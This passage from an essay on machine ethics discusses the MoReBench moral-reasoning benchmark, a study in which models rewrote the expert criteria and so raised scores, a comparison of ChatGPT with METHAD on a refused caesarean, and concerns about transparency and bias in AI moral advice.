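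The is-ought objection doesn't apply to MoReBench as a measurement of how well models meet these experts' criteria. It would apply if a developer trained a model to score highly and concluded that the model now reasoned well about ethics, because that conclusion also assumes that the criteria are good.

### Models correct the marking scheme

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench's criteria make models look worse than they are. They asked models to write criteria for a good answer, as the experts had done. In 100 dilemmas, the lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the experts' lists. The same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68% to 72%.

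This is good evidence that a model can learn about a consideration and still leave it out of an answer. But the lists from LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%, while its ordinary answers scored 54%. Perhaps even small models have learned a lot about ethics, or perhaps a long list of standard considerations will cover most of what an expert writes about any dilemma.

Zhu and Lazar also found that 2.26 times as many points appeared only in the models' lists as only in the experts'. Much of the surplus was about how to reason or present an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The experts had slightly more unique points than the models on consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878). Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' extra points may not count as moral considerations.

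Their most striking result comes from editing the experts' criteria. MoReBench's instructions say that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without being tied to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. After 44% of the criteria were rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

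Some of the experts' criteria were too demanding. A phrase such as "suitable and humane" can turn one requirement into two, so that an answer meeting only one of them fails. But the experts also had instructions to make their criteria specific to each dilemma, which made it harder to keep them general. Rewriting the criteria only to make them more general was likely to make the test easier. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the best model scored 91.8, so the test barely separated them.

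Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a model that meets 60% of the criteria is better or worse than a person. Experts answered 30 dilemmas for MoReBench, which gives a small comparison of this kind. Even good answers by philosophers fell well short of full marks by other philosophers' criteria, though the answers were only about 500 words long, which limited how much they could cover.

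The rewriting also changes who sets the standard. In GenEth, the program detects a contradiction and the ethicist decides how to fix it. Here one model flagged some of the experts' criteria as faulty, and another approved the corrections. If the experts had reviewed the changes, the result would have been closer to reflective equilibrium. Zhu and Lazar recommend human supervision when models write criteria in future.

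### Asking a chatbot

Many people can now get moral advice from a general chatbot without using anything like METHAD. Meier compares ChatGPT with METHAD using a 2023 test in which a woman in labour refuses a caesarean that her obstetrician thinks she needs. ChatGPT discussed beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice in turn but didn't recommend a decision. It also confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable.

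According to Meier, ChatGPT's worst mistake was to treat operating on a pregnant woman against her will for her own sake as equivalent to doing so for the baby's sake. Meier thinks only the second could be justified. So ChatGPT, like METHAD, had trouble with competent refusals. But some ethicists would reject forced surgery even to save the baby, and they would mark the answer differently. The test involved only one case and a model from 2023, and Meier warns that later models may not have the same faults.

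METHAD recommends a course of action without explaining it in words. A chatbot does give an explanation, but it may not reflect how the chatbot reached its answer. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, object that staff who relied on a black box couldn't explain or justify their decisions to patients. METHAD avoids only part of this problem, because a doctor could find out that one arrow had a large weight but still couldn't explain to a patient's family why that weight was right.

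It is also harder to say whose judgements a chatbot has learned. Meier thinks its answers may come to reflect majority opinion on many ethical questions, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train it further on people's preferences between answers. Chiu and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the models they tested were better at Kantian and utilitarian reasoning than at virtue ethics. The is-ought objection to learned values applies to both stages of training if anyone treats the result as a moral authority.

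Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study of perceived moral expertise by Danica Dillion and colleagues, in which Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The ratings show that people find the model's advice convincing. But if Susan Leigh Anderson is right that ethicists have an expertise others lack, the raters were not well placed to judge who had it.

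Language models also have some of the faults that experiments have found in philosophers. Zhu and Lazar mention one study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Another study they mention found stronger cognitive biases in models' moral decisions than in people's. These faults are easier to study in a model than in an ethicist, because a researcher can present the same case to a model in a thousand wordings, each in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
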